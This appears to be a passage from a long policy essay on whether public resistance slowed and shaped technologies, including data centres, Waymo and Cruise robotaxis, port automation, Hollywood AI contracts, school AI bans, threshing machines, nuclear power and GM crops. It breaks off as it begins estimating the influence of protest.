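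None of the 27 measures that voters approved in November requires anyone to test an AI model, report an accident or let inspectors see how a company uses its systems. New York's pause has similar limits. It aims to protect electricity customers, the environment and local communities, according to the governor's press release, reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. The order exempts the Empire AI research consortium, but the exemption depends on a facility's purpose, not on the safety of its models.

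This mismatch is partly due to legal powers. A zoning board can measure noise at the edge of a property, but it usually has no authority over the software inside and no staff to assess it. A developer could pay for its own power lines, recycle all its water and silence its fans, and then use the building to train a model that nobody outside the company has tested. Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments still need to hold the companies accountable.

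States have more room to bargain than zoning boards. Hochul has promised to try to repeal sales tax exemptions for very large data centres. A state that kept such an exemption could offer it only to companies that let outsiders test the models they train there. Companies could refuse and build elsewhere, so the condition would work best if several states adopted it. But the residents who now fill council meetings would have to ask for outside testing, and most of them want lower electricity bills instead.

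## Has resistance slowed driverless cars and AI at work and in schools?

Resistance has kept driverless taxis out of some American cities, but technical difficulty and cost have probably held the technology back more. Most American drivers are still afraid to ride in a driverless car, yet Waymo, the largest American operator, is expanding quickly. Unions have won limits on automation in ports and film studios, mostly to protect jobs and pay rather than safety. Schools in New York City and Los Angeles have restricted AI before there is much good evidence about how it affects learning.

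### How afraid are people of driverless cars?

AAA, an American motoring organisation, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In early 2017, 78% said yes, according to Fortune (2017). Automotive Fleet's *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that the share fell to 63% in a second 2017 survey but was back above 70% by 2019. Between those two surveys, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) reports that six in ten drivers were afraid in 2025, while 13% said they would trust such a car, up from 9% a year earlier.

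Another survey, the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), found that drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis (driverless taxis) and privately owned driverless cars between 2019 and 2025. They increasingly preferred cars that assist them but leave them in charge. This fits the finding by Biały and colleagues that people tend to support AI more when it helps a person than when it replaces a person's judgement.

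The decline in comfort may be smaller than it looks, because the AAA Foundation analysed only drivers who had some familiarity with vehicle automation. In 2019, this group may have been mostly enthusiasts. As more ordinary drivers heard about the technology, average comfort could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

### What the Cruise crash stopped

California's state agencies, not its cities, decide which driverless cars may operate. In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials objected. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analysed the public comments sent to the commission. People complained that the cars drove unpredictably, broke traffic rules and got into conflicts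 with other road users. The commission approved the service despite these complaints, most of which were about faults that engineers could fix.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The car's software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

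Cruise's dealings with regulators made the damage worse. A law firm's review, which Cruise later published, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the crash. Staff tried to show officials a video of the whole crash, but connection problems probably kept some of them from seeing the dragging, and nobody pointed it out. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a written report that also omitted the dragging. Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a separate $1.5 million fine from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

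California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then stopped driving nationwide, and its chief executive left. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after investing more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. GM instead blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise was already resuming operations when GM pulled out, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. Both explanations may be right, since a company that loses a year to a crash has to spend more to catch up with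 its competitors. But regulators suspended Cruise over a dangerous fault and missing information, so the case is weak evidence about the effect of public fear alone.

Cruise used the pause to make its cars safer. It corrected the software, recalled its cars and hired engineers to investigate the cause. The engineers also found a mapping error that kept the car from recognising it was already in the outermost lane. The agreement that settled the criminal charge required a safety compliance programme and annual reports for three years. GM gave up on robotaxis less than a month after prosecutors announced the agreement, so few passengers benefited from these improvements.

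### Where driverless taxis operate

Waymo kept operating in San Francisco after the Cruise crash. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*. The table compares the totals, in millions of miles, with those Waymo published for the end of 2025.

| Area | To December 2025 | To June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
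| Phoenix | 68.6 | 92.1 | 34% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 53.5 | 82.4 | 54% |
| Los Angeles | 37.9 | 67.1 | 77% |
| Austin | 10.7 | 21.1 | 96% |

In these four areas, Waymo drove 92 million miles in six months, more than half its total for all previous years. Atlanta added 8.6 million miles to the June total. The Bay Area, where opposition was fierce in 2023, had become Waymo's second-largest market.

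Resistance has been more effective where the law still requires a human driver, because opponents only have to keep the law as it is. In January 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed allowing some robotaxi services outside New York City. She withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. In Boston, city councillors and the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, have pushed for a rule requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving car.

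Baidu was providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week in China by October 2025. In 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan had petitioned the city to limit Baidu's cars, saying they were taking its drivers' income, but the service continued. Chinese cities open roads to driverless cars zone by zone, so officials can expand a trial without a public vote.

Japan has allowed driverless cars under special permits since April 2023, but most services have been small. One of the first, a slow cart service in the town of Eiheiji, stopped for months after a cart bumped into a bicycle. When Waymo came to Tokyo in 2025, people first drove its cars to collect data.

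Europe is also behind the United States and China in deploying driverless cars. The European Union allows a manufacturer to register only 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. Britain passed a law on automated vehicles in 2024, but it was not due to take full effect until the second half of 2027, though pilot services were to be allowed from spring 2026.

The number of robotaxis in a country does not match public attitudes there. Japanese and South Korean adults were among the most comfortable with driverless cars in the ISSP survey, but Americans, who are unusually worried about AI, have far more robotaxis. The money and engineers available to a few American and Chinese companies explain the difference better than attitudes do.

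### Was the technology ready earlier?

Driverless cars arrived slowly even in Arizona, where politicians welcomed them. The governor invited companies to test there in 2015, and Phoenix became Waymo's first market. But Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, did not open a driverless service to the public there until 2020. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users* reports that Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with safety drivers in 2019, but only 65,000 miles without them between January 2019 and September 2020. The law did not require such a slow start, so Waymo must have held back because of its own doubts about the technology or concern about the consequences of a bad crash.

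Waymo tested its cars thoroughly in that time and continued to expand in stages. *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Waymo's own study by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, examined the company's first million driverless miles and found no reported injuries. A million miles is too few to prove that the cars were safe, since even human drivers in these cities have only a few injury crashes over that distance. But a serious flaw would probably have become apparent before Waymo had thousands of cars on the road.

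Developers with fewer resources still find it difficult to make driverless cars safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, a free driverless system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It demonstrated only six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Robotaxi companies' cars may be safer than this free system, but it would be reckless to assume that every car sold as "driverless" is as safe as Waymo's.

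Technical difficulty therefore explains most of the delay before 2020. Resistance has mattered more since then, because Waymo now has a product it could offer in New York or Boston if the law allowed it.

### Do Waymo's cars crash less than people?

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, serious injuries or airbag deployments than human drivers in the same areas. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less common. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

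Waymo has since published figures for all 271.3 million miles. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human figure for injuries includes an adjustment, because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment, it would be:

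*3.77 × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 2.56 injury crashes per million miles*

Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower, so the adjustment does not create the result.

These miles are still too few to compare deaths reliably. At the average American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles would result in about three deaths, so a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crash less. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as scraping the underside of a car while entering a car park, so Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police.

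Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less common. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, though Waymo had driven few miles there.

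Teoh and colleagues based their judgements on reports that the companies wrote themselves. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from all American operators and found that the written descriptions often left out important facts. For example, 7.5% of crashes with an injury looked too minor to report to the police because the description didn't mention the injury. But even if Teoh and colleagues had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, its rate of such crashes would still be 36% lower than that of human drivers.

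Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind. Jang compared types of crash rather than crashes per mile, so this does not show that driverless cars crash less often overall. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate other companies' crash rates.

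The comparison with human drivers also includes people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that accounted for this, using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars with safety features such as automatic braking, so having a modern car explains little of Waymo's advantage.

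NHTSA's order requiring companies to report crashes, in force since 2021, made most of this research possible. The order doesn't make any company wait to launch. If it also required companies to publish their mileage, researchers could check every operator in the same way.

### How many lives would waiting cost?

If driverless cars are already safer than human drivers, resistance to them may lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND, estimated how many more people would die if the cars were held back until they were 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver, rather than released when they were 10% safer. It made the comparison across 500 possible futures, which differed in how fast the cars improve, how fast people adopt them and how safe ordinary cars become.

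Releasing driverless cars early would save more lives than waiting, over 15 years in nearly all of the conditions considered and over 30 years in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) details two scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
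|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simple formula shows where the difference comes from:

*lives saved per year = deaths without driverless cars × driverless share of miles × safety improvement*

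Suppose 37,000 people would die on American roads each year without driverless cars. If driverless cars cover 2% of miles and are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 74 lives a year. Once they cover 80% of miles and are 90% safer, they save 26,640.

If use and safety both rise in a straight line and the number of deaths without driverless cars stays constant, then by the formula early release saves about 1.9 times as many lives as late release, the same ratio as in RAND's scenarios. But the cars save less than a tenth of those lives before 2035, while they are still far from perfect. Early release saves more lives mainly because people start switching 20 years sooner, so most of them already have the cars by the time the cars are very safe.

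The main objection is that early crashes could turn the public against driverless cars. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash to a crash "could grind the industry to a halt" and cause the greatest loss of life over time. RAND's report therefore suggested a middle ground between cars that are barely better than human drivers and cars that are nearly perfect.

By the same simple formula, early release would save more lives than waiting until 2040 unless a backlash at the start delayed the whole process by about 14 years or more. The crashes so far have had much smaller effects. Uber's crash in 2018 and Cruise's in 2023 ended those companies' programmes, but Waymo continued to expand. A crash that killed several children in a Waymo might have a larger effect now that Waymo dominates the American market.

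The model also assumes that the cars need to drive many miles to improve. RAND expected large improvements to be difficult before wide deployment. Yet Waymo reached its current record after driving less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. Its cars have an easier task than those in RAND's scenarios, which people could buy and use anywhere. But its experience suggests that small, closely watched services can provide much of the learning that RAND expected from mass sales.

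Kalra's husband ran a company that was developing driverless vehicles when RAND published the report. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work. The assumptions are public, so anyone who suspects bias can change them and see how the results change.

People also disagree about how safe the cars should be. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, complained that Americans expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that human drivers are too dangerous to be a good standard. Someone who takes a robotaxi instead of a train may be less safe, even if the robotaxi is much safer than an ordinary taxi.

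### Dockworkers and automated cranes

Dockworkers have more power to stop automation than taxi passengers do, because a strike can close ports along a whole coast. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas to demand higher pay and protection against automation. The strike ended after three days with an agreement to raise wages by 62% over six years, but the two sides left automation to later negotiations.

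The U.S. dockworkers' union and port employers settled their dispute over automation in January 2025, a week before the extended contract was due to expire. In December, Donald Trump, then president-elect, had publicly supported the union, writing that the savings from automation were not worth the harm to workers. The new contract continued an existing ban on fully automated equipment. Employers may add semi-automated cranes but must add union jobs with them. Members approved the contract in February 2025, and it runs until September 2030.

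The dispute therefore delayed full automation at these ports until at least late 2030. But employers might not have built many fully automated terminals by then anyway. These terminals are expensive, and the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, found in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones.

West Coast dockworkers belong to a different union, which accepted employers' right to automate in 2008. Several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now use automated equipment. Ports on both coasts can buy the same cranes, so the union contract is a likely reason for part of the difference in automation.

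The ILA has since tried to prevent companies from moving automated work to other countries' ports. In November 2025, it met dockworkers' unions from around the world in Lisbon to plan joint action against automation. If these unions succeed, shipping companies will find it harder to avoid restrictions by changing ports.

The contract does little directly for safety. Automation can make moving containers less dangerous by keeping people away from heavy machinery, but it can also create new hazards where people and machines still share a yard. Adding workers with each new crane protects jobs, but it may not make the crane safer.

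### AI in Hollywood

Film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and actors for 118 days. The issues included pay, income from streaming, and AI. The strikes shut down much of American film production, but they did not stop technology companies from developing AI that writes scripts or generates video.

Under the writers' contract, AI could not count as a writer, so a studio could not use a chatbot's draft to reduce a writer's pay or credit. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to disclose when material they gave writers was AI-generated. But writers could still use AI if the studio agreed.

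Actors won the right to consent to digital copies of themselves and to be paid when those copies are used. Studios had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using a wholly artificial performer in place of a human. Video game actors went on strike over similar issues in July 2024 and approved a contract with AI protections a year later.

These conditions limit how studios use AI but set no fixed delay. A studio could use a digital copy of an actor on the day the contract took effect if the actor agreed. The conditions also protect actors, who could lose income and control over what they appear to say if studios could reuse their faces without permission.

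The agreements bind only the studios that signed them. In September 2025, a producer said talent agents were interested in Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" from a company outside the Hollywood studios. The actors' union objected that the character had been built from the work of real performers without their permission. The union can make it harder for a studio to use Norwood, but it cannot stop someone from making a film with the character and putting it online.

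### Human operators in trucks

The Teamsters have campaigned for laws that require a trained human in every heavy driverless truck. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2023 by a large majority and another in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that state regulators already had enough authority over the trucks.

Driverless trucks stayed off California's roads after the vetoes because a separate state rule, older than the Teamsters' bills, already banned testing those over about 10,000 pounds. That rule has therefore delayed them longer than the union has. In April 2025, regulators proposed allowing tests in stages, starting with a human safety driver.

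Meanwhile, companies tested the trucks elsewhere. In spring 2025, Aurora, a driverless truck company, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with no one in the driver's seat, which Texas law allowed. Within weeks, Aurora put a human observer back in the seat at the request of PACCAR, which makes the trucks, but said the observer was not there to drive. PACCAR had obtained something close to what the Teamsters wanted without a strike or a new law, although the observer was a temporary measure.

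A human operator may or may not make a truck safer. An operator can take over when the software fails, but people find it hard to stay alert for hours with nothing to do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety warns about this problem in cars that drive themselves under supervision. A safety rule would therefore have to require tests of whether operators react in time, not just require someone in the seat.

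### School bans and the evidence on learning

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's "AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?" (September 2026).

Both districts had tried something similar before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on school networks in December 2022, and New York City did so in January 2023. New York reversed its decision after four months, when its schools chancellor said the first reaction had overlooked AI's potential. Four months was too short for much useful testing.

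There is still little strong evidence for or against the restrictions. Education Week's "Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple" (November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test whether AI caused a change in learning. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

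An experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey shows why the type of use matters. Students who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Students with a tutoring version, which gave hints rather than answers, did even better in practice and scored about the same in the exam as students who had no chatbot. Banning both versions would prevent the harm from the ordinary chatbot, but it would also prevent schools from finding out whether a better tutoring version could help.

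A World Bank study in Nigeria found large gains in English and other skills after six weeks of after-school sessions in which teachers guided students' use of a chatbot. But the comparison group had no after-school sessions, so the gains may have come partly from the extra teaching.

The bans delay AI in classrooms more than they delay children's use of it. A 12-year-old at home in New York can still ask a chatbot to write an essay, and no teacher will see how she uses it. The districts could learn from the delay by letting some randomly chosen schools use a tutoring system under supervision and comparing their students' exam results with those of other schools. If they wait a year or two without such a test, they will face the same decision again with little more evidence about their own students.

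## What did resistance to earlier technologies do to their speed and safety?

Resistance probably slowed the spread of threshing machines in southern England for some years. It also added to the cost of American nuclear plants and kept nearly all genetically modified crops out of European fields. The effects on safety were more mixed. Reactors became safer mostly because their operators learned from accidents, while the fossil fuels that replaced closed reactors killed people. Europe's pause on new modified crops left time for some good experiments, but protesters destroyed others.

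### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm workers used to separate grain from straw by beating it with flails. The work lasted most of the winter and could provide half of a labourer's winter income. Andrew Meikle, a Scottish inventor, built the first practical threshing machine in 1786. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as before.

In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to riot, and the unrest spread across 45 counties. Over the next two years, rioters broke machines, set fire to farms and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those described in official farming surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke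 out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of parishes without one.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the soil. The early machines paid off only for wheat, and English farmers found wheat harder to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had about as much unrest before 1830 as those with light soil, so the soil probably affected the riots mainly through the machines. A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, and 0.218 fewer riots:

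*riots per recorded machine = −0.218 ÷ −0.034 ≈ 6.4*

The evidence that machines caused riots is much better than the evidence on how many they caused, and the estimate of 6.4 riots per recorded machine is hard to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which would imply about 0.40 riots per parish, but the actual average was 0.31. Part of the problem is that most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertised one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, a real machine caused about 0.7 riots. The implied total of 0.40 riots per parish is still too high, but the margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 10 riots per recorded machine, and the lower end would fit the actual average.

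The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where a labourer who lost his winter work could look for another job.

### Did the riots delay the machines?

The Swing riots did reduce the use of threshing machines at first. Collins, in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, reports that many farmers put their machines away to placate the labourers or because their landlords told them to. Special courts sentenced 227 people to death, though only five were hanged, and transported hundreds more to Australia. But these punishments did not make it safe to own a machine. Griffin (2009), in *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something After Swing?*, found that open machine-breaking in south-east England had nearly ended by 1832, but that arson was far more common in 1831 than in any year before the riots. One farmer at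 Fareham received several "Swing" letters and then lost property to fire, although he had long since stopped using his machine.

Historians disagree about the longer delay. In the abstract of *Rage Against the Machines*, an early version of their study, Voth and Caprettini (2017) reported that the adoption of new technology and the rate of patenting slowed for decades in areas where people had rioted. They left this out of the article they published three years later, so the claim deserves less weight than their findings about the riots themselves.

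Low wages, rather than riots, may have held back threshing machines in the south. Macdonald argues in *The Progress of the Early Threshing Machine* that the machines barely paid there, because labour was cheap after the Napoleonic Wars, and that many southern farmers hardly seemed sorry to lose them. In the north, where farm wages were 37% higher by the middle of the century, most large grain farms had threshing machines by 1815, and there were no riots. Macdonald also counts 21 patents for threshing machines between 1789 and 1817 and none between 1818 and 1840. The riots began in 1830, so they can't explain the first twelve years without patents.

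Collins likewise links the faster spread of the machines after 1835 to farms' growing need for labour, and later to workers leaving the countryside. But fear also seems to have had some effect. Employers were still cautious in the 1860s, and many farmers at first threshed only their wheat by machine and left the barley to men with flails. The riots probably delayed adoption by some years in places where the machines were only just worth buying.

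Nothing suggests that anyone used those years to make the machines safer, although they were dangerous. Macdonald quotes a farmer who warned in 1789 that the moving parts should have covers, because they caught women's long clothes and the tails of men's coats. Parliament did not require guards until 1878, when machines were threshing nearly all of Britain's grain. The rioters had wanted winter wages, much as today's dockworkers want jobs, and some of them got those wages for a few years.

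### Who made nuclear power expensive?

American nuclear plants became cheaper at first as companies built more of them, but from about 1970 each new plant tended to cost more than the last. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) blames regulation and public opposition, drawing on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, a colleague at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. By this account, safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build, so utilities built fewer of them and engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

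Other estimates are lower. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, calculated in 1990 that stricter rules had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of a plant. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the costs by item in 2020 and found that "soft" items such as engineering and the supervision of workers caused more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

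These explanations conflict less than they seem to. If a new rule forces two hundred pipefitters to stop and wait for a revised drawing, the utility records the cost as labour and supervision. So a large share of "soft" costs does not rule out regulation as a cause, but a utility that managed its site badly could also blame its waste on regulators.

Protest must have contributed less than regulation to the decline in reactor construction, because regulators also had other reasons to act. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. New fire rules followed, and they would probably have followed without any protests. Utilities also had other reasons to stop building. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates rose. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor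 they ordered between 1974 and 1978. The decline began well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for it.

Protesters could still raise costs by delaying construction, even without changing any rule. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a plant at an even pace and borrows the money at 10% interest. If the work takes six years, the utility owes about $1.37 billion when the plant opens. If lawsuits and hearings stretch the same work to twelve years, it owes about $1.93 billion.

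Opponents of nuclear power had the most influence where the law made plants depend on their cooperation. After Three Mile Island, a plant needed an emergency plan for nearby residents. In 1983, Suffolk County, New York, declared that the area around the new Shoreham plant on Long Island could not be evacuated safely, and refused to take part in planning. The plant cost about $6 billion and never sold power commercially. In France, the national government made such decisions and kept building despite large protests. Korzekwa notes that costs rose there too, but much more gradually.

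### Did reactors become safer?

The extra requirements of the 1970s did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The industry had the time and knowledge it needed to prevent it, but lacked a way to pass the knowledge on. A valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to give operators clearer instructions, but the warning never reached the Pennsylvania plant.

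The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident concluded that regulators had concentrated on equipment and neglected the people who ran it. It also warned that the sheer volume of regulations could make plants less safe. But the expensive equipment helped, since the containment building kept in nearly all of the radiation.

American nuclear plants became much safer after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Regulators demanded better training and clearer control rooms, and the utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share reports of faults. Around 1980, a typical American reactor had several emergency shutdowns a year, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one. These gains came from conditions imposed on plants already running. Delays to new plants contributed little, and may have done harm by keeping older designs in service. Public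 hostility may have helped indirectly, because every utility knew that another accident anywhere in the country could end the industry.

In 2008, the owner of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, far above the plant's defences, but did not raise the defences. A tsunami hit the plant in March 2011, and three reactors melted down. Japan then set up a new regulator, which required stronger protection against tsunamis and more backup power before any reactor could restart. The first reactor restarted in August 2015. Local opposition and court orders kept some reactors closed for longer, but the safety improvements came from the new requirements.

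### Deaths from the substitutes

Closing a reactor removes the risk of a meltdown during operation, but the electricity it supplied has to be replaced. Germany's anti-nuclear movement dates from the 1970s and helped to create the Green party, which joined the government in 1998 and won a slow phase-out of nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident, amid mass protests and the threat of losing state elections to the Greens. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last three in April 2023.

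The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to predict how each would have operated without Germany's nuclear phase-out. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. In an early version of the study, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the published version, they put the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths.

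Those figures depend on how deadly a given amount of pollution is, and on what else Germany would have built if it had kept its reactors. But the conclusion holds unless the figures are far too high. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that a government would have to greatly overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents to think the phase-out worthwhile.

Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions of Japan after the country shut down its nuclear plants following the 2011 Fukushima accident. Households used less power because of the higher prices, and more people died in very cold weather. The researchers estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that held 28% of the population. If the rest of the country had extra deaths at the same rate, the total would be about 4,600. The government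 has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, though the evacuation killed many more people, especially the old and ill.

Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that the government's energy-saving campaigns also raised mortality, particularly on very hot days, because people turned off their air conditioning. Protesters are responsible for only part of the deaths from higher prices and from the campaigns, because the accident initially closed the reactors and inspectors had good reason to examine them before they restarted.

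### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europeans paid little attention to genetically modified (GM) crops until 1996. That year, British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, and the first shipments of GM soya arrived from America. A few months later, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Newspapers grew more hostile to GM food, though neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with it. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Campaigners pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients, and by spring 1999 the big British chains were doing so.

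A new genetically modified (GM) crop needed approval from a weighted majority of the European Union's national governments. In June 1999, five governments announced that they would block further approvals until the rules were stricter, and together they had enough votes to do so. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law had ordered a moratorium.

Europe then adopted stricter rules on GM crops. A 2001 law made companies assess a crop's indirect and long-term effects on the environment, monitor it after it went on sale, and reapply for approval within ten years. Rules from 2003 required labels on food in which more than 0.9% of any ingredient was GM. Even with these rules in place, European farmers grew only about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops in 2018, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Europe continued to import large amounts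 of GM soya for animal feed, so resistance changed where the crops were grown more than whether Europeans depended on them.

Britain made the best use of the delay. The government and the seed industry agreed that nobody would commercially grow certain GM crops, which tolerated a powerful weedkiller, until researchers had compared them with ordinary crops on working farms. For each crop, researchers split about 60 or 70 fields in half, sowed the GM variety on one side and the ordinary one on the other, and counted weeds, seeds and insects. The weedkiller worked so well that the GM halves of beet and spring rape fields had fewer weeds and fewer butterflies. The GM halves of maize fields had more weeds. In 2004, the government refused to support the beet and rape. It accepted the maize with conditions, but the company that owned the maize then withdrew it as uneconomic.

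The experiments found a real hazard that laboratory tests of the food would have missed, and the government acted on it. But opponents made such experiments harder to run. In July 1999, Greenpeace activists cut down a trial field of maize in Norfolk, and a jury later acquitted them. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Some companies probably lost interest because they no longer expected to sell the crops there, but fewer trials still meant less evidence about the crops' effects.

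Europe's delay seems to have prevented little harm from eating GM food. In 2010, the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research by more than 500 groups and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. In 2016, the US National Academies compared the health of North Americans, who had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with that of western Europeans, who had eaten very little. They found no difference that they could attribute to the food. This comparison was possible only because North America had adopted GM food while Europe refused it.

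A government in 1999 could not have known this, and caution had some value, but it also had drawbacks. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim reviewed 147 studies and found that farmers who adopted GM crops used 37% less pesticide on average. The reduction would probably be smaller in Europe, since many of the largest ones came from insect-resistant cotton in poorer countries.

### How much did protest matter?

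In 2023, a researcher who had taken part in AI protests tried to estimate how much protest had contributed to several famous cases of restraint. The measure is a difference between two probabilities:

*influence of protest = chance of restraint with protest − chance of restraint without it*

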